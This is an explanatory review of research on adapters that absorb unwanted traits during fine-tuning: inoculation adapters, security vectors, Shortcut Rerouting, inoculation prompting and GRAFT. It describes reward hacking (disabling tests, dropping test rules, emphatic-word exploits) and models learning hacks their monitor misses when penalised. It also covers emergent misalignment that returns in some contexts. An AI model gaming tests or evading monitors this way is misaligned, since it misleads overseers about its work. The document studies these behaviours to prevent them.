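A language model trains by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). As in the product of experts, the gradient shrinks when another module already predicts the correct answer. If a frozen adapter raises the probability of a token in harmful advice from 0.10 to 0.90, the gradient on that token's logit shrinks from −0.90 to −0.10. Tokens that show the desired trait should keep nearly their full gradient, because the frozen adapter doesn't make them more likely.

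In a product of experts, the bias-only model is combined with the main model at the output, whereas a frozen adapter changes the vectors inside the network, and the task adapter learns from those changed vectors. Some of what the task adapter learns may therefore work only while the frozen adapter is attached. Losing the undesired trait when the frozen adapter is removed does no harm, but some of the desired trait could be lost too.

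Riché and colleagues call their frozen adapters inoculation adapters. In most of their experiments, the loss at the start of the second stage was lower with the frozen adapter than without it, so the adapter accounted for part of the training data. This is weak evidence on its own, since an adapter trained on almost any chat answers might lower the loss a little.

In one of their two controls, a frozen adapter with random weights, scaled to the same overall size, gave about the same results as ordinary training. In the other, an adapter carrying an unrelated trait reduced the undesired trait in several experiments, but significantly less than the matching adapter did. So the content of the frozen adapter matters, not just its presence. This explanation may still be incomplete, because Ward and colleagues got better results with a disposable adapter that keeps learning, though with only one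 training run per method.

### Security vectors

In *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) used this design to protect a chatbot from harmful fine-tuning data. A few harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, which is a problem for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. The frozen adapter is a LoRA, whose weights they call security vectors. The second stage trains the weights of the chatbot itself, Llama-2-7B-Chat, instead of a task adapter.

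Those weights keep moving during the second stage, and the LoRA has to go on producing the harmful behaviour as they do. Zhou and colleagues therefore prepare it by solving

min_θ E[ min_θₛ L(f(X; θ, θₛ), Y) ],

where θ stands for the model's weights, θₛ for the LoRA's, X for a harmful request and Y for a harmful answer. For every step that changes θ, the LoRA takes several steps to catch up.

All the main experiments used the same LoRA, trained on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo scored the fine-tuned models' answers to harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of answers with the worst score, averaged over three test sets.

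| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary fine-tuning | With security vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 23 | 0 |
| 100 harmful examples | 47 | 0 |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 55 | 0 |
| 10 examples of an "obedient agent" | 60 | 0 |
| New task only | 4 | 0 |
| New task and 1,000 harmful examples | 54 | 0 |

The new task was to recall facts about 100 invented people and present them in a fixed format. With the security vectors, the model learned it perfectly, even when the data included 1,000 harmful examples.

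Most of these tests make the separation fairly easy. The harmful examples are separate from those for the new task, so the model never has to learn one thing from an example while ignoring another. The 1,000 harmful examples also come from the same collection as the 100 used to train the security vectors. The "obedient agent" data is a harder test. It contains nothing harmful but teaches the model to identify as an assistant that obeys every instruction. In the answer that Zhou and colleagues print, the model trained with security vectors adopted the new identity but still refused the harmful request.

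After training on 1,000 harmful examples, the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems still fell with the vectors, from 22.2% to 20.5%, compared with 19.6% without them. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the model either learned something else from the harmful data or trained for too long. The vectors also worked less well when the second stage used a learning rate five times as high as the one used to train them, but training new vectors at the higher rate solved this.

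### Shortcut Rerouting in image generation

*Preventing Shortcuts in Adapter Training via Providing the Shortcuts*, by researchers at Snap, applies the same principle to image generators under the name Shortcut Rerouting. The permanent adapter has to insert a particular person into generated images. Training usually gives the adapter a photo and minimises the error in reproducing it, so the adapter learns to copy the pose, expression and lighting as well as the person. If the person smiles in the reference photo, a request for a snarling face may still produce a smile.

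Let X be the photo, A the adapter, G the image generator and L the reconstruction error. Ordinary training minimises

E_X[ L(G(A(X)), X) ].

Shortcut Rerouting adds a frozen module S_C, which gives the generator the confounding factors C, such as the pose:

E_X[ L(G(A(X), S_C(C)), X) ].

After training, the researchers remove S_C and generate images from G(A(X)), leaving the pose to the text prompt.

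They tried two kinds of module. One was a ControlNet, an existing type of network that steers a generator with a map, here of the head pose and facial expression. The other was a LoRA first trained on the same photo collection to learn its general look, such as studio lighting. The table compares both with an adapter trained without either module. Head-pose error is the difference in head angle from the image the generator makes for the same prompt without any adapter.

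| Measure | No extra module | LoRA | ControlNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-pose error in degrees (lower is better) | 16.12 | 13.27 | 12.68 |
| Face similarity from a recognition model | 0.7150 | 0.6708 | 0.7118 |
| Identity score from a language model (1 to 5) | 4.793 | 4.719 | 4.794 |
| Expression score from a language model (1 to 5) | 3.07 | 3.43 | 3.69 |

The ControlNet cut the head-pose error by about a fifth and barely changed either measure of identity. The LoRA also improved pose, but reduced face similarity by about 6%. A likely reason is that a ControlNet receives only a map, which contains little information about the person's identity. The LoRA trained on the portraits and could absorb some of the identity that the permanent adapter was supposed to learn. Restricting a bias-only model to the hypothesis similarly limits what it can absorb.

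The ControlNet version also worked with full-body photos. The average error in joint position fell from 167 to 138 pixels, and face similarity rose slightly, from 0.573 to 0.586.

The Snap researchers credit earlier projects with the idea of using a LoRA only during training. In one project, a LoRA learned the content of an image, another learned its style, and only the style LoRA remained in use.

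### Emergent misalignment and inoculation prompting

Emergent misalignment occurs when a language model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples becomes broadly harmful. In the original experiments by Betley and colleagues (2025), models fine-tuned to write insecure code also became more likely to express anti-human views. This trait causes trouble because it carries over to situations outside the training data, which is where a shortcut fails.

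Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, counter the unwanted trait with an instruction instead of an adapter. They add an instruction that asks for the trait to the training examples, fine-tune the model, and leave the instruction out when they use the model. The instruction makes the bad examples less surprising, so fitting them requires less change to the model's general behavior.

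In a simple demonstration, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on solutions to maths problems written in capitalised Spanish. When the training examples included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model later answered new questions in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was to use capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation. The separation wasn't perfect, because the Spanish instruction also made GPT-4.1 learn less capitalisation, though this side effect did not appear in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

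Another experiment supports this explanation. Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob speaks Spanish. A prompt that relied on one of these associations worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned the association, so the prompt has to bring out the trait in the model that is about to be trained.

A single instruction to be malicious was enough to reduce emergent misalignment on three different datasets. The models gave far fewer harmful answers to general questions but still learned the narrow behaviour in the data, such as writing insecure code. Riché and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which the technique worked outside small experiments, reducing emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in a commercial developer's reinforcement learning.

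However, prompting fails when the model refuses to produce the behaviour, as a safety-trained model may when asked for hate speech, or lacks the skill to produce it. Training an adapter requires only data that shows the trait.

### French answers without the harmful advice

Riché and colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk test their inoculation adapters on data in which every example shows both a desired and an undesired trait. They choose pairs in which both traits would normally spread to new inputs, because otherwise a method could look selective just by stopping the model from generalising at all. If the desired trait were skill at the training task and the undesired one were general malice, any method that confined the model's changes to that task would score well.

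In one experiment, which they label B2, the desired trait is answering in French and the undesired one is emergent misalignment. The steps were:

- For the inoculation adapter, they took about 5,000 general conversations from the UltraChat dataset and had a language model rewrite the answers to be badly misaligned. They trained a rank-32 LoRA for Qwen2.5-7B on the result.
- For the task, they took 5,000 examples of dangerous advice about extreme sports and had GPT-4.1 translate the answers into French. They trained a second LoRA on these while the first stayed frozen.
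- They removed the first LoRA and tested the model on a few hundred new questions that had nothing to do with extreme sports.

A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and harmfulness. Answers that scored above 50 for coherence and above 70 for harmfulness counted as misaligned. Incoherent answers did not count at all, so a model could not look safe by producing nonsense.

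The inoculation adapter reduced misalignment more than inoculation prompting did, and the model spoke French about as readily with either method. Riché and colleagues plot these scores but do not tabulate them, so the results show how the methods rank but not the exact differences between them.

The adapter had seen neither French nor extreme sports. In six experiments, Riché and colleagues also trained adapters on the same questions as the task, with answers rewritten to show only the undesired trait. They compared the two kinds by suppression strength,

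(U_ordinary − U_method) / (U_ordinary − U_untrained),

where U is how strongly a model shows the undesired trait. The value is 1 if the method brings the trait back down to the level of the untrained model, and 0 if it does no better than ordinary training. Adapters trained on the task's own questions were not significantly stronger. A user can therefore prepare an adapter once from any convenient data that shows the trait, and reuse it for other tasks. This is real generalisation across data, but only for a trait that somebody has already identified and demonstrated.

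### A cipher that no prompt can elicit

In another experiment, labelled U1, the undesired trait is a new skill. The training answers are in French, but a cipher disguises every word. The cipher moves the letter at position i forward in the alphabet by

k = (7 + i) mod 21

places, counting positions from 0 and starting again at each word. In "chat", the French word for cat, the shifts are 7, 8, 9 and 10, which gives "jpjd". The desired trait is speaking French, and the undesired one is using the cipher.

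Llama 3.1 70B can't apply this cipher on request, so an inoculation prompt can elicit little of this behavior. The inoculation adapter learned the cipher from about 48,000 enciphered answers to general questions. The task adapter then trained on 50,000 enciphered French answers.

The model still learned the cipher when trained with the inoculation prompt, but learned much less of it with the inoculation adapter. It also began to produce ordinary French, although all the French in the task data was enciphered. The frozen adapter supplied the cipher during training, so the task adapter could lower the loss by learning the language.

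This separation is impressive, but ordinary training hadn't taught the cipher very well either. The quality of the decoded French was close to 0 out of 100 after 5,000 examples, about 5 after 15,000, and just above 20 after 50,000. The experiment doesn't show whether a frozen adapter could keep a model from learning a skill that ordinary training teaches fully.

An inoculation adapter can also learn useful skills along with the unwanted trait. In one experiment, the unwanted trait was sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, and the model was Gemma 2 27B, which had not been trained to follow instructions. An adapter trained on sycophantic answers would also have learned to follow instructions, so training would have pushed the task adapter less to learn this skill. To prevent this, Riché and colleagues first trained a temporary LoRA to follow instructions and kept it attached while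 training the inoculation adapter, which then only had to learn sycophancy.

### Gates that turn the frozen adapter down

Even an adapter that carries only the undesired trait can weaken the desired trait, because the task adapter always trains with that adapter present. Riché and colleagues try to reduce this problem with two gated variants.

In the plain version, a frozen LoRA adds BAx to a layer's output, where x is the input vector for the current token. The first variant, the gated inoculation adapter, multiplies the r numbers in Ax by gate values:

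g(x) = σ(Wx + b),

Δ(x) = B(g(x) ⊙ Ax).

Here σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Training changes only W and b, while A and B stay frozen. The gate values start at 0.5, and the gate learns 30 times as fast as the task adapter, so that it can adjust before the task adapter has learned to compensate for the frozen one. The gate tends to open where the frozen adapter helps predict the training data and close where it hinders prediction. When the gate closes, the task adapter trains in conditions closer to those it will work in after the frozen adapter is removed.

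The second variant, the complementary-gated inoculation adapter, uses the same gate to turn the task adapter down:

Δ(x) = B_I(g(x) ⊙ A_I x) + B_T((1 − g(x)) ⊙ A_T x),

where I marks the inoculation adapter and T the task adapter. If a gate value is 0.8, that part of the inoculation adapter works at 80% strength and the matching part of the task adapter at 20%. The gradient that reaches the matching part of the task adapter shrinks to 20% as well, so it learns least where the frozen adapter explains the data best.

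At deployment, the gates and the inoculation adapter are removed, and the task adapter runs at full strength. This change of scale may be one reason models trained with the complementary version were less coherent than safely trained ones in three of nine experiments. The plain and gated versions did not have this problem.

### Nine experiments and three other methods

The full comparison covers nine experiments with five families of models.

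| Model | Desired trait | Undesired trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stating confidence levels | Poetic style |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Citing academic sources | Misalignment from medical advice |
| OLMo 2 32B | Technical terms | Misalignment from financial advice |
| Qwen2.5 7B | French | Capital letters |
| Qwen2.5 7B | French | Misalignment from sports advice |
| Qwen3 32B | Advertising | Misalignment from sports advice |
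| Llama 3.1 70B | French | Cipher |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Capital letters | Hate speech |
| Gemma 2 27B | Capital letters | Sycophancy |

Besides inoculation prompting, Riché and colleagues tested three methods that also act only during training. Preventative steering adds a fixed vector v to the model's internal vector h at one layer:

h ← h + αv.

The vector v is the average of the internal vectors over answers that show the undesired trait, minus the average over answers that don't. The strength α was 5. Like an inoculation adapter, the added vector supplies the trait, which removes the need for the weights to produce it.

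Concept-ablation fine-tuning blocks the trait instead. It finds directions in the model's internal space that represent the undesired concept, and removes them during training:

h ← h − QQᵀh,

where the columns of Q are the unwanted directions. If h = (3, 4) and the unwanted direction is (1, 0), ablation turns h into (0, 4), while steering along the same direction with α = 5 turns it into (8, 4). Riché and colleagues found the directions by comparing the model's internal vectors with and without the inoculation adapter, which departs from the original method.

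The third method, KL regularisation, penalises the model when its predictions on neutral text drift from those of the original model. The penalty does not distinguish between the desired and undesired traits, so it will probably hold back both.

To average such different experiments, Riché and colleagues rescale each result so that 0 is the untrained model's level of the trait. For the desired trait, 1 is the level after training on data without the undesired trait, and for the undesired trait, 1 is the level after ordinary training on the mixed data. If French answers rise from 10% to 90% after training on data without the undesired trait, and to 70% with some method, that method scores (70 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.75 for the desired trait. They clip scores to the range 0 to 1, which keeps one extreme result from dominating the average but also hides cases in which a method makes the undesired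 trait worse than ordinary training does.

On average, plain inoculation adapters suppressed the undesired trait more than any other method. They also kept less of the desired trait than the other methods. The two gated variants kept about as much of the desired trait as the alternatives, or more.

With only nine experiments, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, and results varied greatly between experiments, so the size of any advantage over prompting or steering remains uncertain. The choice of experiments favours the adapters, because the last three rows of the table contain traits that Riché and colleagues picked for being hard to elicit with a prompt. This also puts preventative steering at a disadvantage, since its vector comes from the model's answers to such prompts.

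The tuning, however, favours the alternatives. In the four misalignment experiments, the results for prompting and steering were each the best from three prompts, one of which was itself the best of ten rewordings. For KL regularisation, the result was the best from three penalty strengths in every experiment. Riché and colleagues trained only one inoculation adapter per experiment and used it as it was.

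The desired trait was most clearly lost in the other three experiments on misalignment, where the desired traits were academic sources, technical terms and advertising. Plain adapters kept less of these traits than prompts did. Riché and colleagues suggest that such traits may be too entangled with the misalignment to separate, but they have no direct evidence. If they are right, the adapters only reach a different compromise, with less of both traits.

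### Suppressed traits that return

A trait that ordinary tests no longer detect may still be in the model. Riché and colleagues describe earlier evidence that after several remedies for emergent misalignment, including inoculation prompting, models behave well on standard questions but become broadly misaligned in contexts that resemble their training. Tan and colleagues had already noticed that some instructions could bring the misalignment back.

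An inoculation prompt may encourage the model to show the unwanted trait in some contexts, because the model learns the trait in the presence of a certain text and later inputs can resemble that text. An inoculation adapter is removed entirely, so no user input can switch it back on. But the task adapter may still have learned to show the trait in some contexts.

To test for a return, one has to allow for contexts that would affect any model. Riché and colleagues define the strength of the effect as

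[U(context, trained) − U(neutral, trained)] − [U(context, original) − U(neutral, original)],

where U is again the level of the undesired trait. Suppose that a trained model gives misaligned answers 12% of the time in some context and 2% of the time in a neutral one, while the original model does so 3% and 1% of the time. The effect of training is then 10 − 2 = 8 percentage points.

They looked for such effects in three experiments, with about 2,000 questions per test. Inoculation prompting left several strong effects. Plain inoculation adapters left none that were clearly new, since the few that appeared were also present in the original or the safely trained model. The gated version left a few weak effects, and the complementary version left more, though weaker than those from prompts. Better retention of the desired trait therefore came with a greater risk that the undesired one would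 return.

An automated search supported the same conclusion. A language model held 20 conversations of up to ten turns with each trained model and tried to provoke harmful answers. Riché and colleagues then tried the most effective attempts on all the models, and misalignment did not rise significantly in those trained with plain adapters. Such a short search can't rule out that misalignment returns in untested contexts. It is most likely to return in contexts related to the subject of the training data, because the frozen adapter carries the trait but not the subject.

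Users can still elicit the undesired trait by asking for it directly. Such requests often worked after every kind of training, including safe training, though the effect was weaker in that case. Riché and colleagues suspect that any fine-tuning weakens a model's trained refusals.

### Several traits at once

None of the language-model studies attached several absorbing adapters for different traits at once. Zhou and colleagues used one set of security vectors for one behaviour, and Riché and colleagues used one inoculation adapter for one trait in each experiment. The temporary LoRA in the sycophancy experiment was not an absorbing adapter, because it carried a wanted skill and was removed before task training began.

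The Snap researchers did attach several modules at once, combining the LoRA for general appearance with the ControlNet for pose and a third module for the background, but they show the results only as pictures. In their example, the LoRA and ControlNet together produced the right pose but the wrong background, and the LoRA and background module did roughly the reverse. With all three, the pose and background were both close to those in the image that the generator makes without an adapter. This suggests that each module absorbed its own factor, but the researchers report no scores for how reliably this happens or how much identity is lost when the modules are combined.

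The combination is easy to build for language models. With two frozen LoRAs and a task LoRA, a weight matrix becomes W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B_T A_T, and removing the frozen LoRAs leaves W + B_T A_T. It is less clear how well this would work, because the frozen adapters would have been trained separately and together might distort the model's internal vectors in ways that neither does alone. If both traits appeared in the same words, the two adapters could also reduce the gradient on those words twice, much as overlapping bias-only models do in a product of experts.

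In the control, an adapter carrying a trait unrelated to the task lowered the desired trait as well as the undesired one. Attaching many adapters as a precaution might therefore weaken the desired behaviour even when most of their traits are absent from the data. Switching on each adapter only for the examples that need it could limit this reduction, and Riché and colleagues consider this possible for a single adapter. But someone would then have to identify those examples, in addition to naming each trait and collecting data that shows it.

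## GRAFT: sending flagged training examples to a disposable adapter

An inoculation adapter needs data showing the unwanted trait to be available before the main training starts. In reinforcement learning, such data is often missing because the unwanted behaviour appears only after training begins. GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), the method of Ward and colleagues, therefore trains the absorbing adapter during the main training and uses an automatic monitor to flag bad examples. The monitor misses some of them, so the method's success depends largely on whether the adapter also absorbs the unwanted behaviour in those examples.

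### Reward hacking as a shortcut

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes its own answers to a set of tasks. A reward function scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is usually a proxy for what the developers want. For example, a coding task may give full reward to any program that passes a few tests.

Reward hacking means earning the proxy reward without doing the task. It is the reinforcement-learning counterpart of a shortcut, and *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes it in those terms. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) likewise treats reward models' high scores for wordy or flattering answers as shortcut learning.

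Better reward functions can reduce the problem but probably can't eliminate it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, across all the ways a model could behave, this is possible only if one of the two rewards is constant.

Reward hacking is harder to contain than dataset bias. A fixed dataset contains the same number of biased examples throughout training, but in reinforcement learning the model produces its own training data, so a hack that earns a reward becomes more common.

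GRAFT uses the hack monitor only to decide which weights an answer may change, and leaves the reward unchanged. Penalizing detected hacks instead can train the model to hack in ways the monitor misses, because undetected hacks keep their full reward.

### The update rules

GRAFT builds on gradient routing. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method to control which parts of a network learn from which examples. The whole network still makes each prediction, but as training passes the gradients back through the network, it multiplies them by a mask, where 1 lets a gradient through and 0 blocks it. If all the examples of an unwanted kind can change only one region, deleting that region afterwards should remove what the network learned from them. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) applies the mask directly to the gradients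 of the weights, which keeps unwanted learning out of the other regions more strictly than the original method.

In GRAFT, the original language model stays frozen, and each layer's feed-forward block gets two small adapters of equal size, called RETAIN and FORGET. For the eight-billion-weight model Qwen3-8B, the two together add about 0.7% to the number of weights. Each training step has three parts:

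- With both adapters on, the model writes several answers to each target task, and the reward function scores them.
- The monitor divides these answers into flagged ones (F) and unflagged ones (U).
- With only RETAIN on, the model writes answers to separate anchor tasks (A), which offer no opportunity to hack.

If L(S) is the sum of the losses on a set of answers S and N is the total number of answers, the two adapters receive the gradients

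g_RETAIN = (1/N) ∇ [L(U) + 0 · L(F) + L(A)],

g_FORGET = (1/N) ∇ [L(U) + 2 · L(F)],

where each ∇ is taken over that adapter's own weights. Flagged answers change only FORGET, unflagged answers change both adapters, and anchor answers change only RETAIN. After training, FORGET is deleted.

The factor of 2 makes up for the blocked half of the update. Without it, flagged hacks would change one adapter where other answers change two, so training would reinforce them only half as strongly. The monitor would then act as a mild penalty after all, and the model would have a reason to prefer undetected hacks. (Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales updates by the recent size of the gradients, which would cancel the doubling. GRAFT avoids this by computing that size as if there were no routing.)

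Training also scores each answer by subtracting the average reward for answers to the same task, and GRAFT takes that average over the unflagged answers only. Suppose that two flagged hacks and one honest solution each earn a reward of 1, while a failed attempt earns 0. The average over all four is 0.75, so the honest solution would score +0.25 and the failure −0.75. Because the flagged hacks don't reach RETAIN, its scores would be negative on balance. The average over the two unflagged answers is 0.5, so their scores become +0.5 and −0.5.

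GRAFT includes anchor training because users will run the model with only the RETAIN adapter. During training, both adapters together produce the answers to the target tasks, so without anchor tasks, no training would directly improve the version people use.

The adapters are small feed-forward networks. Ward and colleagues also tried LoRAs, but these separated the behaviours less well. They suggest this is because two LoRAs on the same matrix W change it to W + Δ₁ + Δ₂. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ could take any value, the loss would have the same gradient for both, so every unflagged example would train both adapters in the same way. A LoRA's low rank weakens this effect but may not remove it.

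### The banana example

In one of the small test environments, the model answers questions about everyday objects, such as the colour of a banana. A correct answer earns a reward of 1.0. On questions about colour, each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite" adds another 0.1, a flaw in the reward that the model can exploit. The monitor detects all of these words except "indeed".

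| Answer | Reward | Flagged | Adapters that learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | no | both |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | yes | FORGET |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | no | both |
| A banana is actually green. | 0.1 | yes | FORGET |

The penalty in this environment was 10 points, which lowered the reward for "actually yellow" to −8.9 but left "indeed yellow" at 1.1. The model trained with this penalty consistently said "indeed".

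Routing alone doesn't obviously prevent this. If the four answers in the table formed one group, the unflagged ones would average 1.05. Relative to that average, the plain answer would score −0.05 and "indeed yellow" +0.05, so this group would push RETAIN towards "indeed" as well. GRAFT can succeed only if something else weakens that push, for example if training on "actually" also teaches FORGET to produce "indeed".

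### Qwen3-8B on Countdown-Code

The main experiment uses an environment from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026). The model gets a few numbers and has to combine them with arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. It returns one file with its solution and another with the test that checks it, and earns the reward if its own version of the test passes. A separate check, not used in training, determines whether the solution is correct. A hack is an answer that passes the model's version of the test but fails the separate check.

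Models don't always discover such hacks by themselves. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to hack. They then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 worked solutions from a stronger model, of which 1.2% were hacks. These hacks remained in the data because the quality filter kept every solution that passed its own test. After fine-tuning, several of the models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. One reached a hacking rate of 96%, though Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero.

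Ward and colleagues prepared Qwen3-8B in the same way and call the result the base model. The hacks in this environment fall into three broad types: disabling the test, dropping one of its rules, and substituting an easier problem. The monitor detects only the first type. The anchor tasks were ordinary programming problems. The table shows the share of answers that contain a hack, and how well each model solves the problems in a version of the environment where hacking is impossible. It describes in words the results that appear only in a plot.

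| Training | Runs | Hack rate | Solve rate where hacking is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | one evaluation | 4.7% | reference |
| GRAFT | 8 | 1.6% | about 16 points above base |
| GRAFT without routing | 3 | about 22% | similar to GRAFT |
| Reward penalty | 3 | about 26% | plotted only |
| Inoculation prompting | 3 | lower than with no remedy, but not eliminated | below GRAFT |
| Anchor tasks only | 3 | no hacking learned | slightly above base |
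| No remedy | 3 | more than half | far below base on average |

In a separate comparison, "task performance" is 79.2% for GRAFT and 60.2% for the base model. This gap is 19 points, compared with 16 in the table, so the two measures evidently differ.

The most informative control is GRAFT without routing, which uses the same two adapters and anchor tasks and also deletes one adapter at the end, but updates both adapters on every target answer. Its hack rate of 22% shows that deleting an adapter accomplishes little unless the flagged examples were routed to it. Before the deletion, the GRAFT models disabled the test in up to 38% of their answers.

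Under the reward penalty, the model stopped disabling the whole test and learned to drop a rule from it instead, which is the outcome the penalty's critics warn about. A developer who saw only the reward and the monitor's flags would have found nothing wrong. When Ward and colleagues used those two measures to pick the best run of the rival methods, the chosen model hacked in 28% of its answers.

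With GRAFT, the undetected types of hack never became common during training, even while both adapters were on. The low final hack rate is therefore good evidence that GRAFT doesn't drive a model towards undetected hacks, but not that deleting FORGET can remove those hacks once the model has learned them.

Ward and colleagues also ran the trained models on hackable versions of two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and LeetCode. With both adapters on, 30.8% of the LeetCode answers contained the expected results of the visible tests, compared with 8.8% for the base model. This kind of cheating is impossible in Countdown-Code, so FORGET had learned something broader than the hack it trained on. Deleting it lowered the rate to 7.6%. But the increase in hacking depended on prompts that closely resembled those used in training. In four of five prompt variants with a different layout, the model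 with both adapters hacked about as often as the base model.

### Six small environments

The small environments test several kinds of blind spot on SmolLM2-135M, a model with 135 million weights. In each, the model can hack on half of the prompts, which differ from the rest in a feature it can learn to recognise.

| Task | Rewarded hack | Hacks that the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a phrase once | Repeating it more often | Those with other words in between |
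| Add two numbers | Four emphatic words | Those without "indeed" |
| Sort a list | Copying the list unsorted | Those with commas or similar separators |
| Answer questions about objects | Four emphatic words | Those with only "indeed" |
| Name a city's country | Four emphatic words | Those without "indeed" |
| Answer in a given persona | Six flattering words | Those without "beautiful" |

Models trained with a reward penalty hacked almost exclusively in undetected ways, as did models trained with the flagged answers discarded. GRAFT had the lowest hack rates of all the methods and still performed the tasks better than the base model. In some environments the model produced undetected hacks throughout training, and deleting FORGET removed those too. This is direct evidence that the method can generalise from flagged to unflagged behaviour.

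However, the unflagged hacks that GRAFT removed were similar to the flagged ones, such as a different word from the same list. Ward and colleagues also chose the environments so that penalties would fail, and don't measure how often penalties fail in practice. They did not tune the blind spots in GRAFT's favour.

GRAFT can fail depending on which hacks the monitor misses. In the addition task, the monitor detects "indeed" and misses the other three words. When Ward and colleagues reversed this, so that the monitor missed only "indeed", the model trained with GRAFT hacked about 60% of the time. The base model's hacks in this task mostly contained "indeed", so the reversed monitor may have flagged too few of them to train FORGET properly. The same reversal did little harm in the city and persona tasks, where the monitor could still detect a substantial share of the hacks.

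Flags that are missing at random seem to matter less. In another test, the monitor missed up to 90% of the hacks it could normally detect. GRAFT's hack rate stayed below the reward penalty's at every miss rate, though often with lower task performance.

Anchor training in these environments also penalizes hacks flagged by the monitor, which the main method does not do. Separate hack-free tasks were hard to design for such a small model, so the anchor answers, a fifth of the answers in each step, came from the target tasks themselves. The penalty gave RETAIN some incentive to exploit the monitor, though a weaker one than a full penalty would have.

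### Qwen3-32B with one bad example in five labelled

Ward and colleagues also applied routing to supervised fine-tuning, where the examples are fixed in advance. They trained Qwen3-32B on records of AI agents carrying out multi-step programming tasks. Half of the records contained reward hacking, and a random fifth of those were labelled. The labelled records updated only FORGET. About 44% of the unlabelled records also contained hacking. A random 1% of the unlabelled records updated only RETAIN, as anchor training, and the rest updated both adapters.

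The evaluation used 99 new tasks with known grading weaknesses and a prompt that asked the model to exploit those weaknesses instead of doing the work. The model trained with GRAFT never did so. The hack rate was about 30% for both the untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data, from which every hack had been removed. It was about 80% for GRAFT without routing. GRAFT produced about as many correct solutions as perfect filtering.

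These figures come from one training run per method and one attempt per task. Even for this model, zero hacks in 99 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and a second training run might give different results. Without the prompt, most methods hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks, so GRAFT had no clear advantage. These methods included GRAFT without routing, which solved more tasks correctly than GRAFT did.

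GRAFT surprisingly did better than perfect filtering, even though keeping bad examples away from RETAIN should at best preserve the untrained model's own tendency to hack on request. One possible explanation is overcorrection. While FORGET pushes the model towards hacking, RETAIN has to push the other way to fit the honest records, and it keeps doing so after FORGET is removed. Clark and colleagues found a similar effect with bias-only models, where the main model kept cancelling the bias-only model's contribution after that model was removed. The result also has a drawback, as Ward and colleagues point out, because a model that ignores an explicit request for exploits is failing to follow instructions.

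### Why unflagged hacks may disappear too

Ward and colleagues offer three explanations for GRAFT's effect on hacks that the monitor misses.

The simplest explanation is that the model tries fewer undetected hacks. A model that already earns full reward from a flagged hack gains little by discovering another, so undetected kinds rarely appear and training rarely reinforces them. This fits the main Countdown-Code experiment. It can't explain the supervised experiment, where the model doesn't choose its training examples, or the small environments where undetected hacks kept appearing. The effect would also offer little protection if an undetected hack earned more reward than the flagged one.

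Another explanation is inoculation, which works as it does with a frozen adapter. If FORGET has learned enough from flagged hacks to make unflagged hacks likely too, the unflagged hacks cause only small updates to RETAIN.

The remaining explanation is absorption. Training on an unflagged hack may strengthen features that FORGET already contains instead of creating new ones in RETAIN. RETAIN, the adapter that is kept, would then receive a smaller share of the update, whereas inoculation makes the whole update smaller.

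"Absorption" originally had a broader meaning. Cloud and colleagues proposed that routing a few examples to a region creates features there that are useful for related examples. These features reduce the prediction errors on those examples, which weakens the training signal for the rest of the network to learn the same thing. That account includes what Ward and colleagues call inoculation, so experiments that support the broad hypothesis don't show whether inoculation or absorption in the narrower sense is responsible.

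The broad hypothesis has considerable support. Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single number in a language model's internal vectors, and the words most closely tied to that number then included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento". They also trained an agent in a simple game to reach one kind of square and avoid another, with reliable labels for only some squares. Ordinary training taught the agent to avoid the wrong squares where there were labels and to seek them elsewhere. Gradient routing with labels for 5% of the squares did about as well as the other methods with six times as many labels.

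Shilov and colleagues measured how much unlabelled data leaks into the part of the model that stays. They trained a small model on English and Spanish stories, routed Spanish to a region they later deleted, and left 144 million of the Spanish tokens (20%) unlabelled. After the deletion, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model whose training data included 965,000 Spanish tokens, so about 0.7% had leaked. Leakage was lower in larger models, although the largest in this test had only 64 million weights.

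*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) aimed to remove knowledge of specialised subjects such as virology. It measured the remaining knowledge as the fraction of ordinary training that would give the same level, so lower is better for a removed subject. When half of the training data had no labels, routing scored 0.60 and filtering scored 0.85.

Evidence for absorption in the narrow sense has to come from the updates themselves. Shilov and colleagues measured gradient sizes and found that unlabelled Spanish text mainly changed the region set aside for Spanish. But the remaining weights received updates of similar size from both languages, and they conclude that gradient size alone is incomplete evidence. In exploratory tests with GRAFT, Ward and colleagues did not find a strong separation between the adapters, and they call their evidence for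 absorption weak. Roland and colleagues say that nobody has yet directly tested whether absorption explains their result.

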